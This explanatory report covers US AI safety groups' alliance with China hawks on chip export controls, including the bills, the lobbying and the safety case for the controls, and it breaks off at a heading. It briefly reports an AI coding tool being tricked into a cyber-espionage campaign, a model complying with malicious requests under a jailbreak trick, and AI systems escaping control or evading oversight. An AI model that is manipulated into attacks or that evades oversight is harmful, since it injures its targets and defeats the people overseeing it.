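# AI safety advocacy groups and the China-competition argument in Washington

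## The groups, the hawks and the chip bills

A few organisations in the United States lobby lawmakers mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems that help terrorists build weapons or that escape their developers' control. From 2025, several of these safety advocacy groups also campaigned for export controls on AI chips, which are rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods abroad or forbid the sale. They argued for these controls largely in terms of competition with China. Their partners were China hawks, the lawmakers, officials and analysts who put limiting China's power ahead of trade or cooperation with it. The alliance works on chip legislation and has no charter or formal body. By early December 2026, three of the bills it favoured were close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on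 Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent they needed had cleared them for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which lawmakers attach other measures because it passes every year.

Chips matter to both sides because they supply most of the compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Very few firms can make the most advanced ones. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from early 2025, places nearly all of the firms that make advanced chips and the equipment for them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Washington and its allies can therefore restrict a rival's chip supply in a way they could not with software or mathematics.

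### The safety advocacy groups

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. ARI endorsed all three bills in the defense package, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit that in 2023 got hundreds of scientists and executives to sign a one-sentence warning of extinction from AI. The Action Fund endorsed one of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, and thanked five members of Congress, including the Republican chairmen of the House committees on intelligence and on the Chinese Communist Party. Encode, which began as a student movement, sponsored California's SB 1047 with the Action Fund in 2024. The bill would have required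 developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it.

These three groups mainly ask for oversight of American AI developers, including legal requirements for testing, incident reporting and audits, and powers to order corrections. ARI and Encode have also campaigned against preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state AI laws.

Other groups want to pause or ban some AI development. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. ControlAI, which started in London, presses legislators for a similar ban. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that stages protests, wants a treaty to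 halt the training of the most powerful systems. A group that wants American firms to test and report can support a chip bill fairly easily, but a group that wants everyone to stop will eventually need the Chinese government to agree.

Some of the groups' funding is public. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift, in cryptocurrency, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made grants of several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety. But American lobbying non-profits need not publish their donors' names, and neither ARI nor the Action Fund named any when endorsing the chip bills, so outsiders cannot easily tell who paid for this campaign.

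### The China hawks

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, as a leading China hawk in Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts also sponsor chip bills. In the House, Brian Mast chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, and Bill Huizenga chairs its subcommittee on the subject. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren co-sponsors Banks's bill, and Democratic representative Bill Foster co-sponsors Huizenga's, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

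The best-known hawks outside Congress include FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Lawfare reports that McGuire thinks the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* starts from the more commercial premise that the United States can spread its AI technology through the rest of the world more aggressively if exporters can show that chips reach their intended buyers. When Mast introduced his bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* listed FDD Action, the conservative think tank American Compass and ARI together as supporters.

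The hawks stated their aims plainly in the House debate of 12 January 2026, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Huizenga asked whether Americans wanted adversaries to "dominate us militarily and economically". Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, said China and other countries of concern must not use rented American chips for purposes such as training "systems that evade human oversight". A safety group could have written that phrase, but Baumgartner applied it only to foreign developers.

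The aims of the hawks and the safety groups diverge here. If a control keeps ten thousand chips out of a Shanghai data centre and they go to Texas instead, a hawk sees two successes, because China has lost the chips and the United States has gained them. A safety group has to ask what the buyer in Texas will train on them, because a system that escapes its developer's control does harm no matter who built it.

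### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. It looks at what an item is, who will use it and where it is going. Buyers named on its Entity List face special restrictions. For most AI chips, the first test is numerical.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip, so that a maker cannot avoid the limit by selling many small chips in place of a large one. Lawmakers have since added tests of memory speed, because Nvidia was able to design a chip that fit under the earlier limits. When BIS set its first thresholds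 in October 2022, the company released the H800, which was very close to the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, under the limit of 600.

A chip above the threshold needs a licence to go to China, and a president can change the licensing policy without Congress. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe one such change. Applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China had faced a presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review, on condition that a third party test the chips in the United States, that shipments to China stay below half of domestic sales, and that each shipment be subject to a 25 per cent tariff. Much of the legislation is meant to narrow the president's discretion.

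Smugglers usually evade export licensing by declaring a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and reshipping the chips from there, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. The Action Fund estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. It gives no range for the number of chips, though the range should surely be wide because smuggling is hidden.

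Location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be, aims to expose reshipment. In the method that draws the most attention, a server at a known location pings the chip with a challenge, the chip replies with a signature that only its built-in key can produce, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds means the chip is within a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, therefore cannot appear to be near a server in Singapore unless someone has extracted its key. A chip that never goes online sends no reply, which is a warning sign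 but does not reveal where the chip is.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* questions whether such checks would work reliably at scale. It cites the Clipper chip, a government-backed encryption device from the 1990s with a backdoor in which a researcher soon found a major flaw. The comparison is loose because a ping needs no access to anyone's data, although any new firmware gives attackers something to probe. The objection about feasibility has weakened. Nvidia's industry group had called chip tracking untested, but Eastland reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud customers outside the United States to adopt its own location-tracking software.

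A Chinese company that cannot lawfully import certain chips can instead rent time on them at a data centre in Malaysia. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. That changed in November 2026 with a new BIS rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the figure to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run takes.

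### The five bills

The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), or GAIN AI Act, would have required firms seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern to certify that US persons had priority in acquiring them. In practice, American customers would have had a right of first refusal. Chips they did not want could still have gone abroad, but not at a better price than Americans were offered. The bill was dropped during the defense negotiations of 2025.

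Cotton's bill on chip smuggling, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, and obliged exporters to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. A later draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. Opponents fear a remote "kill switch". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" one, but the clause it quotes only bars construing the law as *requiring* one. Cotton's original text also told the department to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

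Mast's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), borrowed from the law on arms sales. BIS would send Congress each proposed licence for a country of concern, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution, under a fast-track procedure from 1976. The president could veto the resolution, which limits Congress's power. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from Banks and Warren, kept the 30 days' notice but dropped the vote. It added a flat ban on chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which would cover Blackwell chips but not the previous generation's H200. It also called for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" containing "a whole-of-government framework to win the artificial intelligence race". That wording would put into law the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are racing to the most powerful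 AI and that the United States must win. According to Eastland, the version bound for the defense bill would block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and includes a provision against remote access.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) shifts the target from chips to the machines that make them. It gave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their exports. It also covers servicing, where the stakes may be highest. ChinaTalk points out in *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still maintain advanced tools in Chinese plants, while American toolmakers cannot. Negotiators have since softened the bill's ban on servicing into a licence requirement. ChinaTalk expects the law to be close to permanent, but the House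 text as introduced expires after five years.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the use of controlled chips over a network as it regulates their shipment. BIS could restrict a use only after the Commerce Secretary found that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The November rule has not made the bill redundant. BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority, and WilmerHale reads the rule as expanding powers the bureau already held.

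Nearly every duty in these texts falls on someone who sells, ships, hosts or services hardware. None requires an American developer to test a model, report an accident or halt a training run. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest, with security standards and yearly audits for American firms that want to place chips abroad without a licence, but these rules protect the chips from theft and don't govern what the firms train on them. The GAIN AI Act would even have steered scarce chips towards American laboratories. The groups have therefore put effort and political capital into legislation that restrains a foreign rival but doesn't regulate how American developers build the systems the groups also fear. The groups and their critics disagree about whether this reduces the danger, either directly or by winning allies for later oversight, or speeds up the race.

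## How safety groups came to argue from competition with China

The safety advocacy groups that campaigned for chip controls in 2025 adopted a policy that others had designed, along with most of the arguments for it. By 2022, a small circle of researchers and officials had worked out how the United States could use its control over chips to slow Chinese AI. Some of them had ties to the people and funders behind AI safety, and people still dispute how much those ties mattered.

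### The October 2022 controls

The first Trump administration supplied the legal tools. It put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, then found that suppliers could get round the restriction by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 it turned to the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. The rule let the administration stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from selling to Huawei.

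The Wire China (2025), which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the next step to two institutions. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The China hawk Chris McGuire led its research, and in 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report. The other was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Jason Matheny ran. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports there urging the United States and its allies to restrict the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

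By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration, most of them at the National Security Council or the White House science office. As early as the transition, they had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to AI chips. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia was then about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors. The rule came out on 7 October.

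Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, a research organisation with long-standing ties to the American military. The foundation also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

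Some critics infer from these careers and grants that people worried about runaway AI in effect wrote the 2022 rule. There is much less evidence about motive than about who worked where. Officials who spoke to The Wire China explained the controls in terms of military and strategic advantage. The Commerce Department's published justification focused on supercomputers that help China design nuclear weapons and missiles and watch its own citizens. Private motives may have differed, and Matheny's background makes it plausible that his did. Some people close to that circle recall that chip controls appealed partly because they would set China back without speeding up American development. But the rule can easily be explained without hidden influence from people worried about runaway AI. The Trump administration had already developed the means to impose such controls, and Biden told his team to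 "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. Foundation money helped pay for research that informed the rule, but nobody has shown that fear of losing control of AI determined its contents.

RAND's role is less clear. Matheny had left the White House to run it before the rule appeared, so RAND probably had more influence on what followed. Transformer reports that two beliefs spread among Biden's officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was close, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage over all others. These beliefs could help explain why the administration kept tightening the controls in 2023 and 2024, but they explain less about the rule, which came out a month before ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, the chief executive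 of the AI developer Anthropic, credited a RAND draft for the "entente strategy" he set out in 2024, in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips.

By the end of Biden's term, people in Washington could believe both that advanced AI was extremely dangerous and that America had to build it first, so the safety groups did not have to work out how to combine those views themselves.

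### A capital without the word "safety"

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks linked the two events, claiming in remarks quoted by Transformer that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In February Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance in AI.

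Groups that wanted oversight of American developers therefore had few ways to influence the executive branch. Policymakers were far more receptive to arguments about China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

She exaggerated, at least about chips. Everyone in the new administration talked about beating China, but they disagreed about whether withholding chips was the way to do it. David Sacks believed America would win when the world ran on American technology, and he preferred that China run its AI on American chips rather than build its own. Former officials complained to The Wire China that export controls had become something to trade in negotiations with Beijing. The groups therefore appealed to the administration's stated goal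 of beating China to argue against its chip policy, and they found allies among congressional hawks and former Trump and Biden officials.

For ARI this was less of a conversion than the dates suggest. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework* included a statement from ARI's president, Brad Carson, made before Trump's inauguration, while Biden's last big chip rule was still in preparation. "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI," Carson said, warning that the Chinese Communist Party would exploit any loophole. He may have had the November election result in mind. But he had also served as undersecretary of the Army and as an acting undersecretary of defense, so he probably talked in terms of national security before it was a tactic.

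ARI's first efforts under the new government were defensive. In March 2025 the White House budget office moved to withhold about $20 million, more than a tenth of the budget, from BIS, the export-control bureau. Axios (2025) reported that ARI objected to the cut.

In April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth. Carson warned that the sales would help China surpass the United States in critical AI capabilities and asked for immediate restrictions to keep America ahead in "the global AI race". He also argued that limiting chip sales would give Trump leverage over China, which had just restricted exports of rare earths.

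The following Tuesday the Commerce Department confirmed new licensing requirements for the H20. MacKenzie welcomed the news in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. The letter probably did not cause the decision, since in it Carson referred to earlier statements that the administration meant to restrict the chip. The trade argument was also a weak basis for a lasting restriction, because leverage is meant to be given up in exchange for something. In August the administration let H20 sales resume in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

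### What the groups wrote

From September 2025 the groups' letters and endorsements rested on several different threats, and these fit a safety group's aims to very different degrees.

Supporters argued that the GAIN AI Act was needed because chips were scarce. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent Senate leaders a letter signed by Carson and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass. Carson and Cass pointed out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had been sold out about twelve months ahead in late 2024, and that chips made for China used the same scarce memory and packaging lines as chips made for Americans. Every sale to China could therefore make an American start-up, university or laboratory wait longer. Nvidia denied that there was a shortage. Carson and Cass replied that if supply was ample, Nvidia could fill its American orders first and still sell to China, so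 the bill would cost it nothing. They called the measure "an America First pro-innovation, market-based approach" that would protect the country's lead in AI.

At the end of October ARI publicised a second letter for the bill. Its signatories included Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser; David Feith, who had worked on the National Security Council; and McGuire, who had helped prepare the 2022 controls. In *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, MacKenzie quoted Carson's argument for selling chips to American labs first: "If we want our labs to develop the best AI, the solution is easy". Trump had met Xi Jinping that week and discussed chip sales, so the letter also served as a warning against a deal.

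The argument for giving American laboratories more computing power is the hardest of the groups' arguments to reconcile with their purpose. Carson and Cass called computing power the "jet fuel" with which these laboratories train new models, and they asked Congress to make sure the laboratories got more of it. ARI wants the government to oversee some of those same laboratories. Chip controls may once have appealed partly because they slowed China without speeding up America, but supporters promoted the GAIN AI Act as a way to speed America up.

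The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made a more conventional security case for the Chip Security Act. The group said smuggled chips were "powering everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems". The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's military, and the Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese state monitors closely. The act was supposed to make it possible to find diverted chips without backdoors or changes to the hardware. In making this argument, the group asked for nothing that would help American developers move faster. A location check could in principle serve other purposes later, including verifying an international agreement, but the Action Fund did not mention that possibility in its endorsement.

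Distillation emerged as a new threat in 2026. In distillation, a developer sends huge numbers of queries to someone else's model and uses the answers to train its own. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in April the White House warned of industrial-scale campaigns. Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, wrote to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, within days of that warning. He argued that distillation still takes computing power, both to run the queries and to train and deploy the new model, so a government that wanted to stop it should also stop chip sales to China. In the passages Defense One printed, Gastfriend argued only from theft and access to computing power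 and did not make the safety argument that a copied model can lack the original's safeguards.

The same month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) commended Trump for requesting $215 million more for BIS at "a time of intensifying strategic competition". A year earlier, it had opposed his cut to the same bureau.

The strongest language came in a letter that two people from the safety groups signed but FDD Action led. FDD Action sent congressional leaders its *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) in June 2026. The 22 signatories included Gastfriend and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that warns the public about the dangers of advanced AI. The rest, who again included McGuire and Feith, came largely from think tanks and advocacy groups on the right. The signatories asked for five measures: the AI OVERWATCH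 Act, limits on remote access, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and sanctions for distillation. They called the effort "inseparable" from competition with the Chinese Communist Party and warned that Chinese gains would "make the race far harder to win". They gave their affiliations for identification only, so Gastfriend and Steinhauser signed for themselves and not for their organisations, though few readers in Congress will have drawn that distinction.

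ARI's own statement a month later was milder. Rocco quoted Carson's warning that American leadership was "at risk" if competitors got the best chips, and described the bills as protecting a "competitive edge". In the same week, Senator Banks announced that the United States was in an AI race whose winner would determine "the future of global military superiority", and said he wanted "continued American AI dominance" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Carson's statement did not use the words "race" or "dominance", but both men argued that senators should vote for the bill because America is ahead and China must not catch up.

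The Chinese state or a company under its influence is the dangerous actor in all of ARI's letters of April and September 2025, the Action Fund's endorsement, the June 2026 letter, ARI's July statement, ARI's announcement of the Pottinger and Feith letter, and the printed parts of the distillation letter. The danger is what that actor would do with AI that works as intended. None of these texts mentions loss of control of AI or terrorists who might use AI to make weapons.

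### Where the safety argument went

The groups still made the argument about AI risk in other documents. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The three discussed loss of control alongside terrorism and rivalry between states, and they recommended better tracking of AI chips. A congressional aide could learn from that paper why a safety organisation might want the Chip Security Act, but not from the Action Fund's endorsement alone.

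ARI's message varied by subject. When Congress left preemption out of the defense bill in late 2025, MacKenzie quoted Carson praising a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers. On the Pentagon's own use of AI, ARI asked for both adoption and safeguards. Gastfriend wanted the military to "supercharge adoption of AI where it can be beneficial", with safeguards to make its systems safe, reliable and interpretable. Rocco set out ARI's complaints about the House's draft defense bill of 2026 in *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department*.

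Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) came closest to joining the two subjects when it discussed a committee that Congress set up in the previous year's defense law. The committee was to study AGI, including how close America's rivals are to building it and what threats they might pose with it. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, ARI said it had helped shape the provision in both chambers. It welcomed the committee as a way to govern powerful AI before it emerges and as a guarantee that the United States "will not fall behind".

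The groups sometimes mixed their separate messages awkwardly. In *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*, Rocco reported that a House committee had approved the MATCH Act and a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, and he repeated ARI's support for more export-control funding. As proof that the public "strongly supports this approach", he cited two poll figures unrelated to chip exports: 75 per cent of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and 76 per cent worried about government surveillance of citizens.

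### Before 2025, and outside the alliance

The movement's best-known texts of 2023 were the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the Future of Life Institute's open letter, published two months earlier. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and named no country. The open letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. It treated the race as one between companies that should be stopped, whereas the letter that Gastfriend and Steinhauser signed three years later supported winning a race between countries.

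In 2024 the China argument came from the groups' opponents. While the Action Fund and Encode were sponsoring SB 1047 in California, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged residents to tell their legislators that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer recounts.

Part of this contrast comes from the subject, since the 2023 texts were general warnings and the later ones supported particular trade measures. It would be fairer to compare only texts about chips. That comparison is easiest for ARI, whose tone barely changed between Biden's last weeks and Trump's first year. The Action Fund's language differs more from that of 2023, and its endorsement of the Chip Security Act would fit on a China hawk's website.

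It was harder for groups that want a pause or a ban to write this way. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence again named no country, and its conditions, scientific agreement and public support, would apply in China as much as in the United States. If PauseAI told Congress, as the June letter did, that Beijing sees AI mainly as a tool for censorship and control, it would have trouble explaining why Beijing should be trusted to keep the treaty PauseAI wants.

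Calling for cooperation with China also carried political risk. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A group with several bills before a Republican Congress had obvious reasons to avoid such criticism, although critics objected early on that arguing from competition with China would intensify the race.

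### Advertisements in the 2026 elections

The alliance also extended to campaign spending, on a small scale. KION reported that Carson and Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman, created Public First and a network of political committees to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic, whose chief executive has long called for tighter chip controls, backed the network's advocacy arm, Public First Action. The Texas Tribune (2026) identifies two committees aligned with Public First Action: Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy PAC.

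Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes the network's first advertisements. Public First Action's first one, in Tennessee, praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. Defending Our Values ran advertisements in Nebraska for Senator Pete Ricketts, whom Axios describes as an advocate of restricting adversaries' access to AI chips. Axios does not describe the content of the Nebraska advertisements, so they may not have mentioned chips. Public First Action also sent candidates a questionnaire. The topics Axios lists include transparency, children, jobs, whistleblowers and national security risks, but not export controls by name.

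The committee spent $262,625 supporting Ricketts, all of it in the primary, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on federal filings. He won the primary, then won the general election by 50.4 per cent to 43.7 with no further help from AI committees. By comparison, Leading the Future, the rival network that favours lighter regulation, was putting $5 million behind a single candidate for governor of Florida.

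## The case that chip controls reduce AI risk directly

Many people who worry about advanced AI would support chip controls even if nobody in Washington cared about beating China. They think the controls reduce risk directly, for four reasons: fewer organisations can build dangerous systems when chips are hard to get, a hostile government has more trouble misusing AI, chips that report their location could help verify a future treaty, and a country with a clear lead can slow down without falling behind. Someone could accept one of these reasons and reject the rest.

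Anthropic has published the most detailed version of the case, in Senate testimony, a policy paper and several essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the same scarce chips. It also has ties to the alliance. Tarun Chhabra, an architect of the 2022 controls, now runs its national security work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei thanked ARI's president, Brad Carson, for comments on drafts. He also wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far pressed for measures that "preserve optionality", such as export controls.

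### Fewer organisations that can build dangerous systems

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. A group that can neither buy nor rent them cannot train one, however good its researchers are. If every developer carries some risk of a disastrous accident, more developers mean more total risk. For illustration, if each had an independent 2 per cent chance of one in a given year, the combined chance would be about 6 per cent with three developers and 11 per cent with six. Having fewer developers also makes an agreement easier to reach, because fewer parties have to sign it and fewer can cheat.

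*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay for people who work on AI policy, compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation. In this comparison, the best policy is to deny other countries the bomb while cooperating with them on reactor safety and waste. Denial alone is second best, and diplomacy alone is worst. The essay responds to Zilan Qian, who had objected that calling export controls "AI safety" damages work with Chinese researchers. It concedes part of her point, which is that people who agree that only a few should control powerful AI can still disagree about who, so Americans should not expect Chinese colleagues to help. It also finds no clear safety reason to hold back Chinese models at their current level, and suggests banning chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent computing power under some monitoring. The BIS rule of November 2026 and the Remote Access Security Act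 do nearly the reverse.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, sets out the fullest strategy based on the nuclear comparison. They want governments to handle advanced chips much as they handle enriched uranium, by recording where each chip is, licensing exports and making a serious effort to stop smuggling. They also want developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. With these measures they are mainly worried about terrorists and rogue states, and they expect China to share that concern, as the Soviet Union shared the United States' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

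To manage rivalry between the great powers, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on the training run, then bomb the data centres if the cyberattacks failed. Each government expects this, so none makes the attempt. Non-proliferation supports the scheme because a government can watch and threaten a handful of rivals but not hundreds.

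The paper gives chip controls a purpose unrelated to winning the AI race, but its argument is hard to reconcile with the hope that a lead would allow more time for safety research. A state far ahead of its rivals would not get a quiet year for that research if they had good reason to attack its data centres before the lead became permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for much the same reason.

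The controls also cut the number of developers by less than the nuclear comparison suggests. They do not limit American companies, and China already has several firms close to the frontier. Published weights weaken the argument further, because anyone can run a published model on far fewer chips than it took to train and can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, criticizes Chinese laboratories for often publishing the weights of capable models. Slowing those laboratories would therefore also delay the release of models that a terrorist group could download. But American companies publish weights too, as Meta did with its Llama models, and none of the chip bills restricts them.

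### Misuse by a hostile government

Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit. It also expects new capabilities to reach the Chinese military within weeks, and says the military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it first, against American infrastructure.

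Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, argued to a Senate subcommittee that chip controls could keep China from closing the gap with the United States in AI. He granted that China had more electricity, more science graduates and far more factories, but said it lacked chips. By his account, the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers produced perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He asked the administration not to allow H200 sales to China, and said that relaxing the controls would one day look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. The administration opened the way to H200 sales the following month.

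His main example was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company linked to the Chinese state tricked Anthropic's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This shows that the danger is real, but chip controls could not have prevented the attack, because the group used an American model. The case does support a preference for having such models run by companies that look for abuse, since Anthropic could see the attack and shut it down. If the group had used a Chinese model on Chinese servers, outsiders probably would not have noticed.

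Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the testers worked for a government competing with China's.

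The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how a general concern about misuse in 2021 and 2022 became a concern about China in particular. The narrower concern omits risks that Amodei himself raises. He doubts that it is safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to governments or to companies, and he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. Restricting chip sales to China addresses neither worry, and it cannot take away tools that China already has, such as the facial recognition system in Xinjiang that Anthropic cites.

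Still, this argument has one clear strength. If fewer chips make for a weaker Chinese cyber force, Americans benefit whether or not American AI developers become more careful.

### Chips that inspectors could find

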